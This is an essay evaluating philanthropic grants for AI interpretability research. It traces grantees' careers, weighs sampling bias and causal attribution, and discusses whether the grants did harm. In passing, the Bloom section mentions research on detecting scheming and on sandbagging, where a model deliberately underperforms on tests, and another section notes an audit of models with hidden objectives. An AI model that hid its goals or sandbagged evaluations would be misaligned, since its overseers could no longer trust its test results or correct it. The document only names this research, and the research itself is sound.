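Bloom's later research on SAEs had more influence than his work on decision transformers. In 2024 he co-wrote a paper on feature absorption, a way in which SAE features can mislead. For example, an SAE may have one feature for words that begin with S and another for the word "snake". The "snake" feature may come to encode the first letter as well, so the S feature doesn't activate on "snake". A researcher who relied on the S feature would then miss that the model represents the word's first letter. Lewis Smith and colleagues listed absorption among the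 reasons for their pessimism about SAEs, and *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) cites the absorption paper. This is good evidence that researchers used Bloom's findings, but only indirect evidence that they used his library.

Bryce Meyer received two LTFF grants, $50,000 in 2023 and $90,000 later, to improve and maintain TransformerLens, the software library that Nanda had created and Bloom had also worked on. Interpretability researchers need to read a model's activations and often change them while it runs. Companies that sell access to their models over the internet generally don't allow this, so researchers download open models and use a library like TransformerLens to do it.

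Turner's team used version 1.4.0 of TransformerLens for its steering experiments, so one funded project relied directly on another. But the team published its first steering results before Meyer's first grant, so this shows that the library was worth maintaining but not what Meyer added to it. Maintenance is easy to undervalue because, when it is done well, other people's experiments keep working and the results appear under their names. Users still depended on the library after these grants, and it needed bridge funding in 2025.

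### Grants without a visible result

The outcomes of grants that didn't lead to a well-known paper or tool are much harder to find. The Long-Term Future Fund's report for May 2023 to March 2024 discusses six grants at length, two of which funded the SAE and steering interpretability research. The fund warned that these six were probably not typical. Nearly 40 other interpretability grants from the same period have only a short description each.

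The fund's descriptions cover what grantees planned to do, so they rarely mention results. The tables published by Bergal and colleagues have the same limitation. Nicholas Greig received $12,990 for "neural network interpretability research", a description too vague to compare with anything Greig later produced. Andrey Tumas received $30,000 for four months of theoretical work on making a model's picture of the world perfectly interpretable. Neither entry names a result, but either grantee might have published one without mentioning the fund, or shared it privately.

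The fund made some grants mainly to help people become better researchers, so publications are the wrong test of those grants. Nathaniel Monson received $70,000 to learn interpretability by following a curriculum Nanda had written, and an anonymous mathematician received $5,300 to retrain. Whether these grants worked depends on what the recipients did next, which may have been unrelated to the project in the application.

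Outsiders can't trace the anonymous grants to any results, including the $275,000 grant for a research platform. Some funded projects failed, as Zhang's anonymised examples of adverse selection show, but Zhang didn't say whether any of those projects were about interpretability.

Bloom's frankness about his first months is therefore unusual. It carried little risk for him because he already had another six months of funding and a more promising project. Someone whose grant had produced nothing and who wanted another would have had good reason to keep quiet.

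The successes described here account for about $436,000 of the broad total of $3.8 million, or 11%. That figure covers the grants to Cunningham, Smith, Ewart, Turner's team, Thiergart and MacDiarmid, Bloom and Meyer. If most of the remaining grants led to little, that would be consistent with either the LTFF's view that a few hits would do most of the good or poor selection. The fund's published results are too sparse to tell the two apart.

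## How many grantees moved into Anthropic, Google DeepMind or new organisations?

At least four of the 55 people in the broad cohort later did research with Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Another founded an interpretability company, one co-founded a software organisation before joining the British government, and one carried on with grants. Author lists, profiles or funders' records clearly show what these seven did. This count includes no later post for the other 48, but it rests on a limited search that did not check every name, so the true number who did research with Anthropic or Google DeepMind is probably higher than four.

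### The fund's one sentence on hiring

The Long-Term Future Fund touched on the question once, in its report for May 2023 to March 2024. Linchuan Zhang believed Anthropic had hired "some" of the independent researchers the fund had paid to work on sparse autoencoders, and that they continued their interpretability research there.

Zhang's statement establishes very little, because "some" could mean two people or ten and Zhang gave no names or dates. It also comes from the write-up of one of six grants that the fund picked out for donors and described as probably unrepresentative. To work out a success rate, a donor would need to know how many SAE researchers the fund had paid and what the rest did next.

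Anthropic's author lists allow a partial check. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet. The paper came out on 21 May 2024 with 26 authors, all under the affiliation Anthropic. Three of them are in the broad cohort: Hoagy Cunningham, Callum McDougall and Monte MacDiarmid. So more than a tenth of the people credited with Anthropic's main SAE paper of that year had earlier received grants as independent researchers. (A fourth name, Nicholas L. Turner, is easy to confuse with the grantee Alexander Turner, who is a different person.)

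On Anthropic's list, only Cunningham fits Zhang's description exactly, though McDougall and MacDiarmid come close. McDougall had shared a $125,000 grant for research on modularity, and MacDiarmid's grant was for papers on steering language models. The independent SAE paper of September 2023 had five authors, and Cunningham is the only one of them on Anthropic's list eight months later. Zhang may still have been right to use the plural, because Anthropic could have hired SAE researchers who worked on something else or had not yet published there.

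The author list of a lab's paper is complete, so a grantee whose name is missing was not credited on the paper. Searching for each person on the grant lists is less conclusive, because finding nothing may only mean that nobody searched hard enough. However, one paper covers a small part of a company, and a grantee missing from its author list could have joined a different team.

An author list also doesn't give terms of employment. Someone listed under "Anthropic" might be a permanent employee, a contractor or a visitor for a few months. McDougall, for example, co-authored Google DeepMind's negative results on SAEs a year after the Anthropic paper. McDougall may have changed employers, or may have worked with one or both companies for a limited time. The two papers show only that McDougall did research with both companies.

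### Seven known destinations

The table gives each grantee's first and most recent known positions after the grant. The dates are those of the evidence, so a person may have started earlier or left since.

| Person | Cohort | First known position after the grant | Most recent known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neel Nanda | Strict | Google DeepMind, 2023 | Google DeepMind, November 2026 |
| Hoagy Cunningham | Strict | Anthropic, May 2024 | Anthropic, March 2025 |
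| Monte MacDiarmid | Strict | Anthropic, May 2024 | Anthropic, March 2025 |
| Callum McDougall | Broad only | Anthropic, May 2024 | Google DeepMind, 2025 |
| Jessica Rumbelow | Strict | Leap Laboratories, founder | Leap Laboratories, no later date |
| Joseph Bloom | Broad only | Decode Research, co-founder | UK AI Security Institute, June 2026 |
| Bryce Meyer | Strict | Independent, on further grants | Independent, July 2025 |

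Sorted by most recent known position, the whole cohort looks like this:

| Destination | Strict cohort | Broad cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | 1 | 2 |
| New organisation | 1 | 1 |
| Government | 0 | 1 |
| University | 0 | 0 |
| Still independent | 1 | 1 |
| Not traced | 30 | 48 |
| Total | 35 | 55 |

The share who reached Anthropic or Google DeepMind depends almost entirely on how one counts the untraced people, shown in the last row before the total. In the strict cohort, three people joined one of the two labs, which is 9% of all 35 members but 60% of the five whose destination is known. In the broad cohort, four people did, which is 7% of all 55 members but 57% of the seven whose destination is known. If every untraced person had also joined one of the two labs, the shares of all members would be 94% and 95%.

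None of these percentages is an estimate of the real share. The low ones would be right only if everyone without a known destination had gone somewhere else. Many of those 48 people are active researchers with published work, such as Alexander Turner, Logan Smith and Bilal Chughtai, and searching for each of them by name would probably turn up a current post quickly. The high percentages assume that the seven people with known destinations are typical of all 55, but several of the seven came to light because they had joined a well-known employer. A range from 7% to 95% is too wide to show whether these grants usually led to a job at a lab.

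The zero counts are equally weak evidence. Zachary Furman received a $40,000 stipend to build experience in interpretability before applying for a PhD, but a grant list can't show whether Furman started one.

A better count would record what all 55 people were doing at a fixed point, such as two years after each person's first grant. Without a fixed point, the same person can be counted in several rows, and an analyst could raise the figure for any one destination by choosing when to look. Two years after his February 2023 LTFF grant, Bloom had been an independent researcher, a MATS scholar and the co-founder of an organisation.

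The few known dates suggest that researchers usually took longer than one stipend to join a lab. Anthropic's paper came out two years after McDougall's first grant, nineteen months after Cunningham's, and fourteen months after Turner's team, which included MacDiarmid, received its money. McDougall, Cunningham and MacDiarmid must have joined some time before the paper appeared, but a stipend lasted about six months, so they needed other support in between.

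### Cunningham, from outsider to Anthropic

In October 2022 the LTFF gave Cunningham $20,000 for six months of research on steganography. Cunningham then moved to SAEs by replicating Conjecture's early published results on the method and posting the replication on LessWrong. A second post, on 17 July 2023, reported that automated scoring rated features found with SAEs above those found by alternative methods.

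Those posts grew into the September 2023 paper by Cunningham and colleagues, with Cunningham as first author. MATS lists Cunningham as its fellow on the project. Cunningham was a newcomer who had started by checking Conjecture's early results, and Lee Sharkey, who helped produce those results, was a co-author of the paper.

In the second half of 2023, the LTFF awarded Cunningham a second grant, of a little over $35,000, to continue and scale up the same project during a six-month MATS extension in London. The grant would probably have lasted until the spring of 2024. Cunningham was still posting alone about SAEs in January and was an author at Anthropic by 21 May, so the move came around the end of the second stipend. In total, the fund awarded Cunningham a little over $55,000.

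The work at Anthropic soon went beyond SAEs. In March 2025 Cunningham and MacDiarmid co-wrote a study on auditing language models for hidden objectives, which are goals that a model has acquired but does not reveal. Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn, two of their co-authors on the 2024 paper, also took part. This is good evidence that two of the three people on the 2024 list were still working with the same group ten months later and were probably not just short-term visitors.

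Of the known careers, Cunningham's comes closest to what a funder of independent research might hope for. There is no sign of an earlier job at a lab, the first grant was among the smallest full-time stipends on the fund's list, and the research that attracted attention was public before the hiring. However, this is only one career, and the count does not include the later jobs of the SAE paper's four other authors.

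### Nanda, a return to a lab

Neel Nanda went from an Open Philanthropy grant for independent research to Google DeepMind, but he had been on Olah's interpretability team at Anthropic before the grant. In November 2026, his profile on the funding site Manifund described him as the lead of DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team.

He belongs in the cohort because he received an interpretability grant while he had no employer. But a reader who wants to know whether grants took outsiders into the labs should leave him out. Without him, the strict cohort has two known moves into Anthropic or DeepMind instead of three, and the broad cohort has three instead of four.

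Nanda also influenced other grantees' careers. Bloom and Lucy Farnik worked under him at MATS. Nathaniel Monson received a stipend to follow Nanda's curriculum, and an anonymous grantee received $7,400 to continue a MATS project with Nanda part-time. People who shared a mentor are likely to have had similar opportunities, especially when the mentor ran a team at one of the labs in question. The 55 careers therefore provide less evidence than 55 unconnected ones would.

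He later became a Manifund regrantor, and his first three donations, totalling $70,000, all supported research on SAEs: $4,000 to train open-source ones, $55,000 for four to six months of independent work on improving them, and $11,000 to study their features. The $55,000 donation was larger than most of the LTFF's interpretability stipends.

### Bloom, from stipends to government

Joseph Bloom took the longest route, drawing on nearly every source of funding available to an independent researcher. Thomas Larsen, who evaluated his LTFF application, had encouraged him to look for a job as well, at organisations such as Redwood Research, Conjecture and Ought. Before the fund's report came out that summer, Bergal and colleagues added a note that Bloom had since received more funding and that Anthropic's interpretability team had mentioned him in its May update.

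Donors on Manifund paid for the next stage, during which Bloom switched to SAEs and joined Nanda's group at MATS. Nanda expected his mentees to publish academic papers, and Bloom wrote in his Manifund progress report that he would probably be close to publishing one by the end of that grant. Lightspeed had funded him for another six months, so he expected to spend most of 2024 on the research and then have results that would justify more funding.

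Bloom writes in his LessWrong profile that he went on to co-found Decode Research, which provides software and other infrastructure for AI safety research. His SAE library was one of its projects. According to MATS's page on him, he also mentored researchers at LASR, another training programme, and the paper on feature absorption came out of that work. He had been Nanda's student that winter and was supervising others within about a year.

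Bloom now heads the Model Transparency team at the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models. The team studies whether people can still monitor and audit AI systems as they become more capable, and how to detect scheming, in which a model pursues its own goals while hiding them from its developers. One of its papers is about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse on a test than it could. The team also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. Bloom published work from this post in May and June 2026.

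DeepMind interviewed Bloom and turned the application down in 2023. Three years later, Bloom was examining a leading lab's unreleased model on behalf of a government. Bloom would count as a failure if success meant joining a lab, but for a funder who cares about safety, the government post may be worth as much as a lab job or more. That is a reason not to measure success by the number of lab jobs.

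Bloom says he values the job because governments will need people who know which rules would work if politicians decide to act on AI risk. If they don't act, he thinks his team can still test the labs' precautions and point out weak safety arguments, which puts some pressure on the companies to improve them. He also argued that government employees have better incentives, because they can't have significant conflicts of interest and many senior people at the institute could work at a leading lab but have chosen not to.

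He was recruiting for his team when he wrote this, so he had a reason to present the work favourably, although he also offered to consider arguments against it. He admitted that some junior staff might be motivated by the hope of a job at a lab. For them a government post would be a step towards that job, as MATS and the stipends had been, and a table made in 2026 would show only that intermediate step.

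### Meyer, still on grants

Some grantees, such as Bryce Meyer, who maintains the TransformerLens library, continued to produce useful work without joining an organisation. Longterm Wiki's *6-month salary to build & enhance open-source mechanistic interpretability tooling* records Meyer's first $50,000 from the LTFF and another $30,000 in July 2025 to keep the library going until longer-term money arrived. Nanda contributed $13,000 to the same appeal. The LTFF's later $90,000 grant for maintaining the library brought Meyer's known grants to three.

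It is unclear whether Meyer stayed on grants by choice. Researchers at many organisations use TransformerLens, but nobody sells it, so work on the library has no obvious employer. Someone doing that work may have to raise money every year or so, even if many researchers depend on it.

Three people who worked on this library cover most of the destinations in the table. Nanda created it and went to Google DeepMind. Bloom maintained it for a time and later went into government. Meyer took over and was still raising money for it in 2025. All three had philanthropic funding and did closely related work, so the kind of research a person did is of little use in predicting where they would go.

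### Rumbelow and the other founders

Jessica Rumbelow's path to founding a company began with a MATS project, in which she and Matthew Watkins discovered anomalous tokens that attracted a lot of attention among AI researchers. She already had a PhD from the University of St Andrews and several publications on interpretability, according to the ARM Fund, a grantmaker for reducing risks from AI that people from the LTFF launched in December 2023.

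In March 2023 the LTFF awarded her $195,000 to start Leap Laboratories. Matthew Gray, who evaluated the application, thought that AI was developing in a way that called for "model-agnostic" methods, meaning ones that work on many kinds of model instead of one design. Leap planned to build an engine that would apply such methods automatically. Commercial uses would then pay for its long-term research. Open Philanthropy recommended another $230,000, which makes $425,000 in total, more than ten times the median stipend. (The $230,000 is not in the broad total for interpretability grants.)

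The ARM Fund reports that Rumbelow launched Leap as a start-up. This fulfilled the purpose of the grant, but it differs from Cunningham's move because the LTFF paid Rumbelow to start an organisation, while Cunningham's job followed a grant for research. When a grant covers the cost of founding a company, the founding is close to guaranteed, so it is more useful to know whether Leap found customers and whether its methods worked on models they had not been designed around. The note on its launch does not include this information.

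None of Bloom's listed grants was for starting an organisation. He wrote software for his own research, other people wanted to use it, and he later co-founded Decode Research to maintain it. That outcome would have been hard to predict from an application about decision transformers.

Other organisations are connected with the same grants, although their founders are not in the cohort. Timaeus received grants from Manifund regrantors and the LTFF, but the money went to the organisation and the lists don't name its staff. According to MATS, the executive director of Timaeus is Jesse Hoogland, a former MATS scholar under Evan Hubinger. While at MATS, Hoogland became interested in how AI systems develop during training. He helped organise two conferences on the subject that led to Timaeus's current research programme.

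Apollo Research, a London alignment organisation, is a harder case. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, received two LTFF grants in 2022, one of $30,103 for nine months of independent AI safety research alongside a PhD, and one of $50,000 for a pilot programme to bring promising people into the field faster. He then went to MATS, where he published several pieces on mechanistic interpretability, and afterwards started Apollo. In a testimonial on the MATS website, Apollo says that founders need to know and trust one another, and that the programme let them see each other's work without committing to anything.

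Hobbhahn did interpretability research as an independent researcher and founded Apollo, which is now well known. He is still outside even the broad cohort, because the rule applies to grant summaries as written and neither of his mentions interpretability or the inside of a network. He comes to mind only because Apollo succeeded. The LTFF gave dozens of grants for "AI safety research" to people who may also have tried some interpretability and then done something less visible, so adding him without them would inflate the success rate.

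The same problem applies to Sam Marks, who led the March 2025 auditing study that Cunningham and MacDiarmid worked on. In January 2023, Marks had shared a $26,000 LTFF grant with two other people. The grant was for three weeks of reviewing different plans for AI alignment, so counting Marks as an interpretability grantee who went on to work with Anthropic would be misleading, even though each part of that description is true at some point in Marks's career.

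Arthur Conmy is missing for a different reason: neither of the LTFF's published lists includes a grant under Conmy's name. The ARM Fund's *Grants* lists $52,000 for Conmy to spend six months working with Nanda on mechanistic interpretability, as one of twelve past grants its team had recommended at the LTFF. The grant fits the strict definition, but the ARM Fund gives no date for it. If it was made between 2022 and 2024, the strict cohort should have 36 members. The omission suggests that other eligible grants may be missing from the lists, besides those recipients asked to keep private.

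### Why successful people are easier to trace

Researchers who join Anthropic are easier to trace than those who return to ordinary software engineering, because they soon appear on papers that list the company as their affiliation. Those who return to software engineering may also be doing well, but they may never write about the move, and an old forum profile may describe them as independent researchers for years.

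A difference of this kind can badly distort the result. Suppose 20% of grantees joined a leading lab, and a search finds 90% of them but only 30% of everyone else. Out of 100 grantees, the search would find 18 of the 20 who joined labs and 24 of the other 80. Labs would then account for 18 of the 42 people found, or 43%, more than twice the true figure. Searching for longer helps only if it finds more of the people who didn't join labs.

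The sources add to the bias. MATS has reason to feature successful alumni on a page meant to attract applicants, and the ARM Fund chose twelve past grants to introduce itself to donors. Although these pages are reliable about the people they describe, they can't be used to work out how many others there were. The MATS page does list a few people in less settled positions, including an independent researcher working on mechanistic interpretability and a former employee of the UK AI Security Institute looking for new work.

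Surveys can have the same weakness. MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. An unsigned analysis of the replies, *Where do MATS alumni go?*, warns that people chose whether to respond and that the sample leans heavily towards engaged and successful alumni. It recommends reading the results as an upper limit on what the programme achieved.

The analysis breaks down 106 of the replies by cohort, with one column for people at AI safety organisations and another for people at leading labs. Across all cohorts, the columns come to about 95% and 81%. At least three quarters of the respondents must therefore be in both, which would make sense only if the categories overlap heavily. The written summary instead puts the share working at AI safety non-profits or companies at between 50% and "80%+". The data therefore don't support using the 81% to claim that four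 in five MATS alumni go to leading labs.

Non-response matters even more. About 90 fellows took part in MATS in the summer of 2024, and 23 survey respondents named that cohort or its extension as their most recent. About 18 of those 23 are in the column for leading labs. Even if that column were accurate, the share for all 90 could be anywhere from 20%, if none of the fellows who didn't respond joined a lab, to 94%, if all of them did. That range is nearly as wide as the one for the seven traced grantees, even though the survey covers a quarter of the cohort.

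Names can also cause errors. Logan Smith publishes as Logan Riggs, and Cunningham and MacDiarmid post on LessWrong as "Hoagy" and "Monte M". The LTFF's list misspells Georgios Kaklamanos's surname. The fund's report lists Thiergart and MacDiarmid as the recipients of the $40,000 grant for papers on steering, but a copy of the fund's grant data lists Alexander Turner instead. Anyone who built the cohort from that data would have missed MacDiarmid, who made one of the three known moves to Anthropic.

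The bias can also work against the labs. Companies keep some of their research private, so an employee who works on unpublished methods or on products may be as hard to trace as someone who left the field. Government staff can face restrictions too. In interpretability, this probably matters less than the bias in the labs' favour, because Anthropic and Google DeepMind both publish a good deal of such research under their researchers' names. But it is another reason not to assume that all 48 untraced people went elsewhere.

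The LTFF could produce a much better figure than any outsider. It knows who its anonymous grantees are and could report, without naming anyone, how many of them joined a lab. Those grantees received more than a quarter of the money in its strict list. The LTFF could also contact everyone it paid for interpretability research and follow up with those who didn't answer. Even ten replies to the follow-up would give some idea of how people who ignored the first message differ from the rest.

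## Did the grants cause these moves, and were they a good use of the money?

Even a complete list of the grantees who joined Anthropic or Google DeepMind would not show that the grants caused them to join. Funders looked for people with solid early research and strong references, and so do labs. Someone with both tends to win grants and do well in job interviews, whether or not the money helped. The effect of a grant is the difference between what the person did and what they would have done without it.

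In the notes that Bergal and colleagues published, Thomas Larsen guessed that if the LTFF turned Joseph Bloom down, Bloom would look for other funding and, failing that, an engineering job at an AI safety organisation such as Redwood Research.

Manifund donors and Lightspeed also supported Bloom later in 2023. But neither had started making such grants when the LTFF decided in February, and the FTX fund that had paid for his retraining no longer existed. By the time the new funders considered him, he had months of LTFF-funded research to show them. A rejection in February would probably have delayed him by several months, and it might have sent him back to industry.

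The grant seems to have mattered much less for Neel Nanda. Asya Bergal, the LTFF's former chair, asked several people what had shaped their careers and published their answers in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). Nanda's list starts with Harry Potter fan fiction he read at 14 and ends with a job at Anthropic, after which he considered it "pretty overdetermined" that he would stay in AI safety. He did not mention the $70,000 grant from Open Philanthropy, which came after that job.

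Marius Hobbhahn, who founded Apollo Research, called his personal grants "super important". He had worried about money and a stable career, and once he had a grant, he felt he had no excuse left. He was also encouraged that somebody was willing to bet on him. But he was just as sure that Apollo would not exist without MATS. Both claims can be true, because he may have needed both the grants and MATS. MATS and the LTFF could then each count Apollo as a success, and a donor who added up their successes would count it twice. Bergal admitted to cherry-picking these accounts, so they show how a grant can matter but are no basis for estimating how often one does.

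### Mentors, papers and a growing job market

Many grantees had a mentor as well as a stipend. When MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes in 2024, 72% of respondents rated mentorship as the most valuable part or a significant part of the experience, and 82% said the same of their fellow participants. MATS had paid $4,800 a month in the summer of 2023, but 30% said they would have taken part unpaid. This doesn't show that stipends are unimportant, since few people could work unpaid for six months as easily as for one summer. But it suggests that for a grantee who joined a lab after MATS, the programme may have helped more than the grant.

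Published research also helped people get noticed. Hoagy Cunningham had a well-known SAE paper before he appeared on an Anthropic author list. A paper is a separate explanation for a researcher's move only if the grant didn't make the paper possible. Cunningham's first stipend was for a different project, so the LTFF deserves only part of the credit.

The job market was also changing. The same stipend would look far more effective at getting researchers into interpretability jobs at labs in a year when the labs were expanding than in one when they were hiring almost nobody. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* attributes some of the AI safety field's growth to the surge of interest that followed advanced language models. It also argues that the field would have grown much less without deliberate efforts to bring people in, though 80,000 Hours makes such efforts itself and so has an interest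 in that conclusion.

### Applicants just above and just below the bar

The best available test would compare people who narrowly got a grant with people who narrowly missed one. In the summer of 2023, when the LTFF's threshold was 2.9, someone who scored 2.95 was probably about as able as someone who scored 2.85, but only the first received money. If many more of the funded group were working at labs two years later, the grants would be the most likely reason.

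The fund's records suit such a study because managers took the most care over scores close to the threshold. The threshold also rose in November 2022, which allows a second comparison. In the Long-Term Future Fund's account of its scoring, Linchuan Zhang described a common kind of borderline applicant as a student or recent graduate of a leading university, perhaps with a mentor who is excited about a project that the fund's managers find unconvincing. Zhang thought the median application of this kind would have just passed before the change and fallen a little short afterwards. Researchers could compare such applicants from the two periods if they allowed for changes in how much the labs were hiring. Bergal and colleagues calculated that the later threshold would have excluded 28% of the fund's earlier 2022 grants, so there would be plenty of grants to study.

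The study would still understate what a stipend does for someone with no other source of money, because some rejected applicants found funding elsewhere, occasionally with the LTFF's help. It would also provide little evidence about applicants who scored far above the funding bar, who may account for most of the fund's successes.

The small sample is a bigger obstacle. If 10% of the rejected applicants and 20% of the funded ones joined a lab, a study would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. The broad cohort has only 55 people, and only some of them can have scored near the bar. The LTFF could reach 200 by including every kind of AI safety grant, but the result would be less informative about interpretability.

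In September 2023 the fund had no careful evaluation of its past grants. Zhang told questioners, in the session with Linch and colleagues, that competent funders ought to have such evaluations and "we aren't very competent". According to Linch (2023), a fundraising appeal by Zhang and Caleb Parikh, outside investigators had started some evaluations by then. They were to compare the impact of the fund's grants with that of Open Philanthropy's and find out which categories of grant had done best. They could do both without contacting rejected applicants, but they would then not learn how much of what grantees achieved was due to the grants.

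In the appeal, Zhang and Parikh also listed some of the fund's best grants and estimated that each project had a fairly high probability of getting money from someone else if the LTFF had refused. Some of those projects were young when the fund supported them, but MATS already had well-known mentors, and a new research group had the backing of the University of Cambridge. A newcomer asking for six months' pay probably had fewer alternatives, so the LTFF's money may have made more difference to that person.

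### What the surveys can and cannot tell

In 2023, Open Philanthropy surveyed 329 people who were working on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. It asked each to name the four most important influences on their career, without offering a list. Bergal reports that 60% named at least one programme or organisation that Open Philanthropy's capacity-building team was funding. University groups were named most often, by 25%, followed by 80,000 Hours, by 20%. Six people named MATS and seven named the FTX Future Fund. The LTFF is not in Bergal's list of common influences, which goes down to those that only five people mentioned.

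That is weak evidence against the stipends. The answers mostly reflect 2020 to 2022, before most of the interpretability grants, and few respondents can have been interpretability researchers. People may also think of an influence as whatever persuaded them to enter a field, and overlook the funding that supported them once they were in it. The survey could also overstate the influence of the programmes at the top of the list. Open Philanthropy found some respondents through organisations it funded, and people may have had those organisations in mind because the organisations' funder was asking the questions.

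The 2024 MATS survey gives a rough benchmark for careers. Of the 72 people who replied, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control, 29% were doing alignment research independently and 1.4% were working on AI capabilities, meaning on making models more powerful. So in a group that had passed a competitive selection and received months of mentoring, only about half had posts in the field. (The 49% includes safety jobs at labs, which the survey did not count separately.)

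However, MATS alumni are not a control group for the grantees. Many of them went on to LTFF stipends, and Bloom took part in MATS while living on grants, so we would be comparing funded people with other funded people. More than half of the alumni did not reply, and those who did were estimating for themselves what would have happened without MATS. About 78% said that a publication of theirs "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program, but "possibly" is a weak claim. The analysis of MATS's 2025 survey also warns that such answers are alumni's subjective views, not a controlled estimate.

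Grants had not led to a job for one respondent in 2024, who had applied for AI safety jobs for years and had found short-term grants too stressful to continue with.

MATS has far more money and staff than a small fund, and it is still working out how to measure its impact. Its *Impact Analyst* (2026), a job advertisement from September, describes MATS's understanding of its own impact as "still more qualitative than it should be". The analyst will try to estimate the value of one more fellow or mentor.

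### The cost of one more researcher at a lab

The cost per move caused by the grants depends heavily on how many moves they caused, which is uncertain. In an invented example, a fund makes 20 grants of $50,000, or $1 million in total, and five of the recipients later join a lab. The causal share is the fraction of those five moves that would not have happened without the grants.

cost per additional move = total spent ÷ (number of moves × causal share)

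| Causal share | Additional moves | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | $200,000 |
| 50% | 2.5 | $400,000 |
| 20% | 1 | $1 million |

The fund's annual report would look the same in all three rows. Nobody can yet do this calculation for the real cohort, because we don't know how many moves there were or what share of them the grants caused. Nanda's account makes a share near 100% hard to believe. For people like Cunningham, who had no known earlier job at a lab, 20% to 50% seems reasonable, but this is a guess.

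In the session with Linch and colleagues, an LTFF manager estimated that paying one more alignment researcher about $100,000 a year forever would cost the equivalent of $1 million today, assuming a 10% discount rate. Each extra move into a lab therefore costs as much as supporting an independent researcher permanently if the grants caused 20% of the moves, or for two years if they caused all of them.

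Grants can also speed up a move that would have happened anyway. If the grants got each of the five researchers in the example to a lab six months sooner, the $1 million bought two and a half extra years of lab research, at $400,000 a year.

All these figures count the whole $1 million as the cost of the moves and include no value for the research done on the grants. The 20 six-month stipends also paid for ten years of research, at $100,000 a year. The early SAE work gives donors some reason to value that research, and those who do may regard any later lab job as a bonus. The same manager argued that the main benefit of a marginal grant was the chance that the recipient would turn out to be surprisingly good, so that somebody would want to keep paying for their work. A funder looking for such people can take a lab's job offer as one sign of having found one. Some grantees who were hired partway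 through a stipend also returned money to the fund.

### Should charity train staff for AI companies?

Larsen had encouraged Bloom to look for a job because he thought people were generally more productive in organisations, and that reasoning applies especially to a leading lab. Eight months after the independent SAE paper, which used small open models, Cunningham was a co-author of research on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that outsiders could use but whose internals they could not inspect. Lab researchers also have more computing power and experienced colleagues, and they can take a finding directly to the people who train the next model. One MATS alumnus, about to join Evan Hubinger's team at Anthropic, said in the survey that the team's research could inform safety policies inside and outside the company.

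Zhang thought safety work at the big labs was a "good-to-great idea", but held this view only weakly to moderately and said reasonable people should disagree.

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) has also raised money on the opposite argument. Its *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps* asks donors to support early-stage researchers outside the major labs and to help balance the influence of AI companies. Every grantee who joins Anthropic makes that outside group smaller. An employee may understand the company's models better than any outsider, but has more to lose by criticising them and less control over what gets published.

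A company that can offer $400,000 a year could afford to train its own newcomers, but it has limited reason to, because a trainee may leave for a competitor as soon as the training ends. A charity can usefully fill that gap. Parikh admitted to being a bit confused about why more organisations did not run larger internship programmes. If a lab would otherwise have trained the person, though, the donors have only saved the lab money.

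Parikh had tried to estimate the effect of a similar problem when Conjecture asked the LTFF for $72,827 to hold a workshop in Japan. He reasoned that an organisation with flexible funds will show donors its most attractive project and spend the money it saves on something they like less. Because of this and his other concerns about Conjecture, he treated the grant as about a quarter as cost-effective as it would otherwise have been, though he didn't think the figure was very reliable. A lab that saves money on training researchers can likewise spend it on building more capable models.

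Some people in the same circles would rather the labs recruited no one. In the discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, one commenter hoped that recent recruitment efforts would produce few new lab employees, and called that outcome "a plus not a minus".

### Could the grants have done harm?

A would-be donor to the LTFF said in reply to the 2023 appeal that they would have sent $300,000 to $400,000 that day if they hadn't worried that AI safety was really "a front" for advancing AI capabilities. The donor noted that several people in the appeal had ties to Anthropic.

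In the discussion under Linch's appeal, Zhang replied that nobody could honestly promise the fund was doing more good than harm. Zhang doubted that any work aimed at the long-term future had more than a 60% or 70% chance of turning out positive, and listed reasons for the donor to worry instead of trying to win the money back. Some grantees went to Anthropic or DeepMind, where their research might serve mainly to make the company look responsible. The fund had not kept good track of its harmful grants. Zhang was also fairly opposed to people taking non-safety jobs at the big labs, and one of the fund's managers begged rejected applicants not to work on capabilities there.

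A large set of uncertain grants is less likely to do good overall if their outcomes are correlated. Zhang compared the grants to coins weighted slightly towards heads, where heads does one unit of good and tails one unit of harm. If 100 independent coins each land heads 60% of the time, the total is positive about 97% of the time. A correlation of only 0.1 between each pair lowers that to roughly 73%, and if all the coins always land the same way, it is 60%. Zhang thought the real correlation was high, though not close to complete, and added that one terrible grant could outweigh all the good ones.

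Interpretability stipends are probably more likely than most to succeed or fail together, because nearly all of them depend on the belief that understanding models will make AI safer faster than it makes AI more powerful.

Another participant listed many ways a promising alignment grant could backfire, such as by producing useful safety research that reassured a lab enough to move faster. This person still favoured funding the research, because without any progress on alignment, capabilities would almost certainly outpace it. Zhang looked for technical safety research that might already have done harm and considered training with human feedback the strongest candidate, but did not mention interpretability.

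The argument resumed in 2026 in the comments on a post by Asya Bergal. She had acknowledged that capacity-building can empower people who make things worse, but judged the overall record very positive. One commenter answered that the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic was loosely a result of such work, and that counting them would probably make the record strongly negative. Oliver Habryka found this plausible but not obvious. He argued that anyone who counts the labs against this work must also count in its favor the decades of public concern about AI risk that came from the same community.

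Habryka also offered a rough test for telling good capacity-building from bad, which is whether it mostly sends people to places that reward them for helping others understand what is happening or for building more powerful AI. He had recommended some of these interpretability grants himself, and a stipend followed by a job at Anthropic could easily fail his test.

MATS staff prefer to compare numbers of people. One of them reported in the same discussion that alumni in safety jobs outnumbered those in capabilities jobs by 8:1. Another commenter used invented figures to explain why even a much worse ratio might be acceptable. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme adds 500 to each side, the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers falls from 10:1 to 7:1. A third person objected that these counts sort people by job title. Safety research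 that makes today's models more reliable also makes them more profitable, so a person in a safety job may be advancing capabilities as well.

The four grantees known to have joined Anthropic or DeepMind all worked on interpretability there, so the warnings about capabilities jobs hardly apply to them, but the disagreement over safety teams still does. A donor who thinks such teams make the labs safer might pay $1 million to add one more good researcher, while a donor who thinks they mainly help the labs go faster would not want that researcher there even for free.

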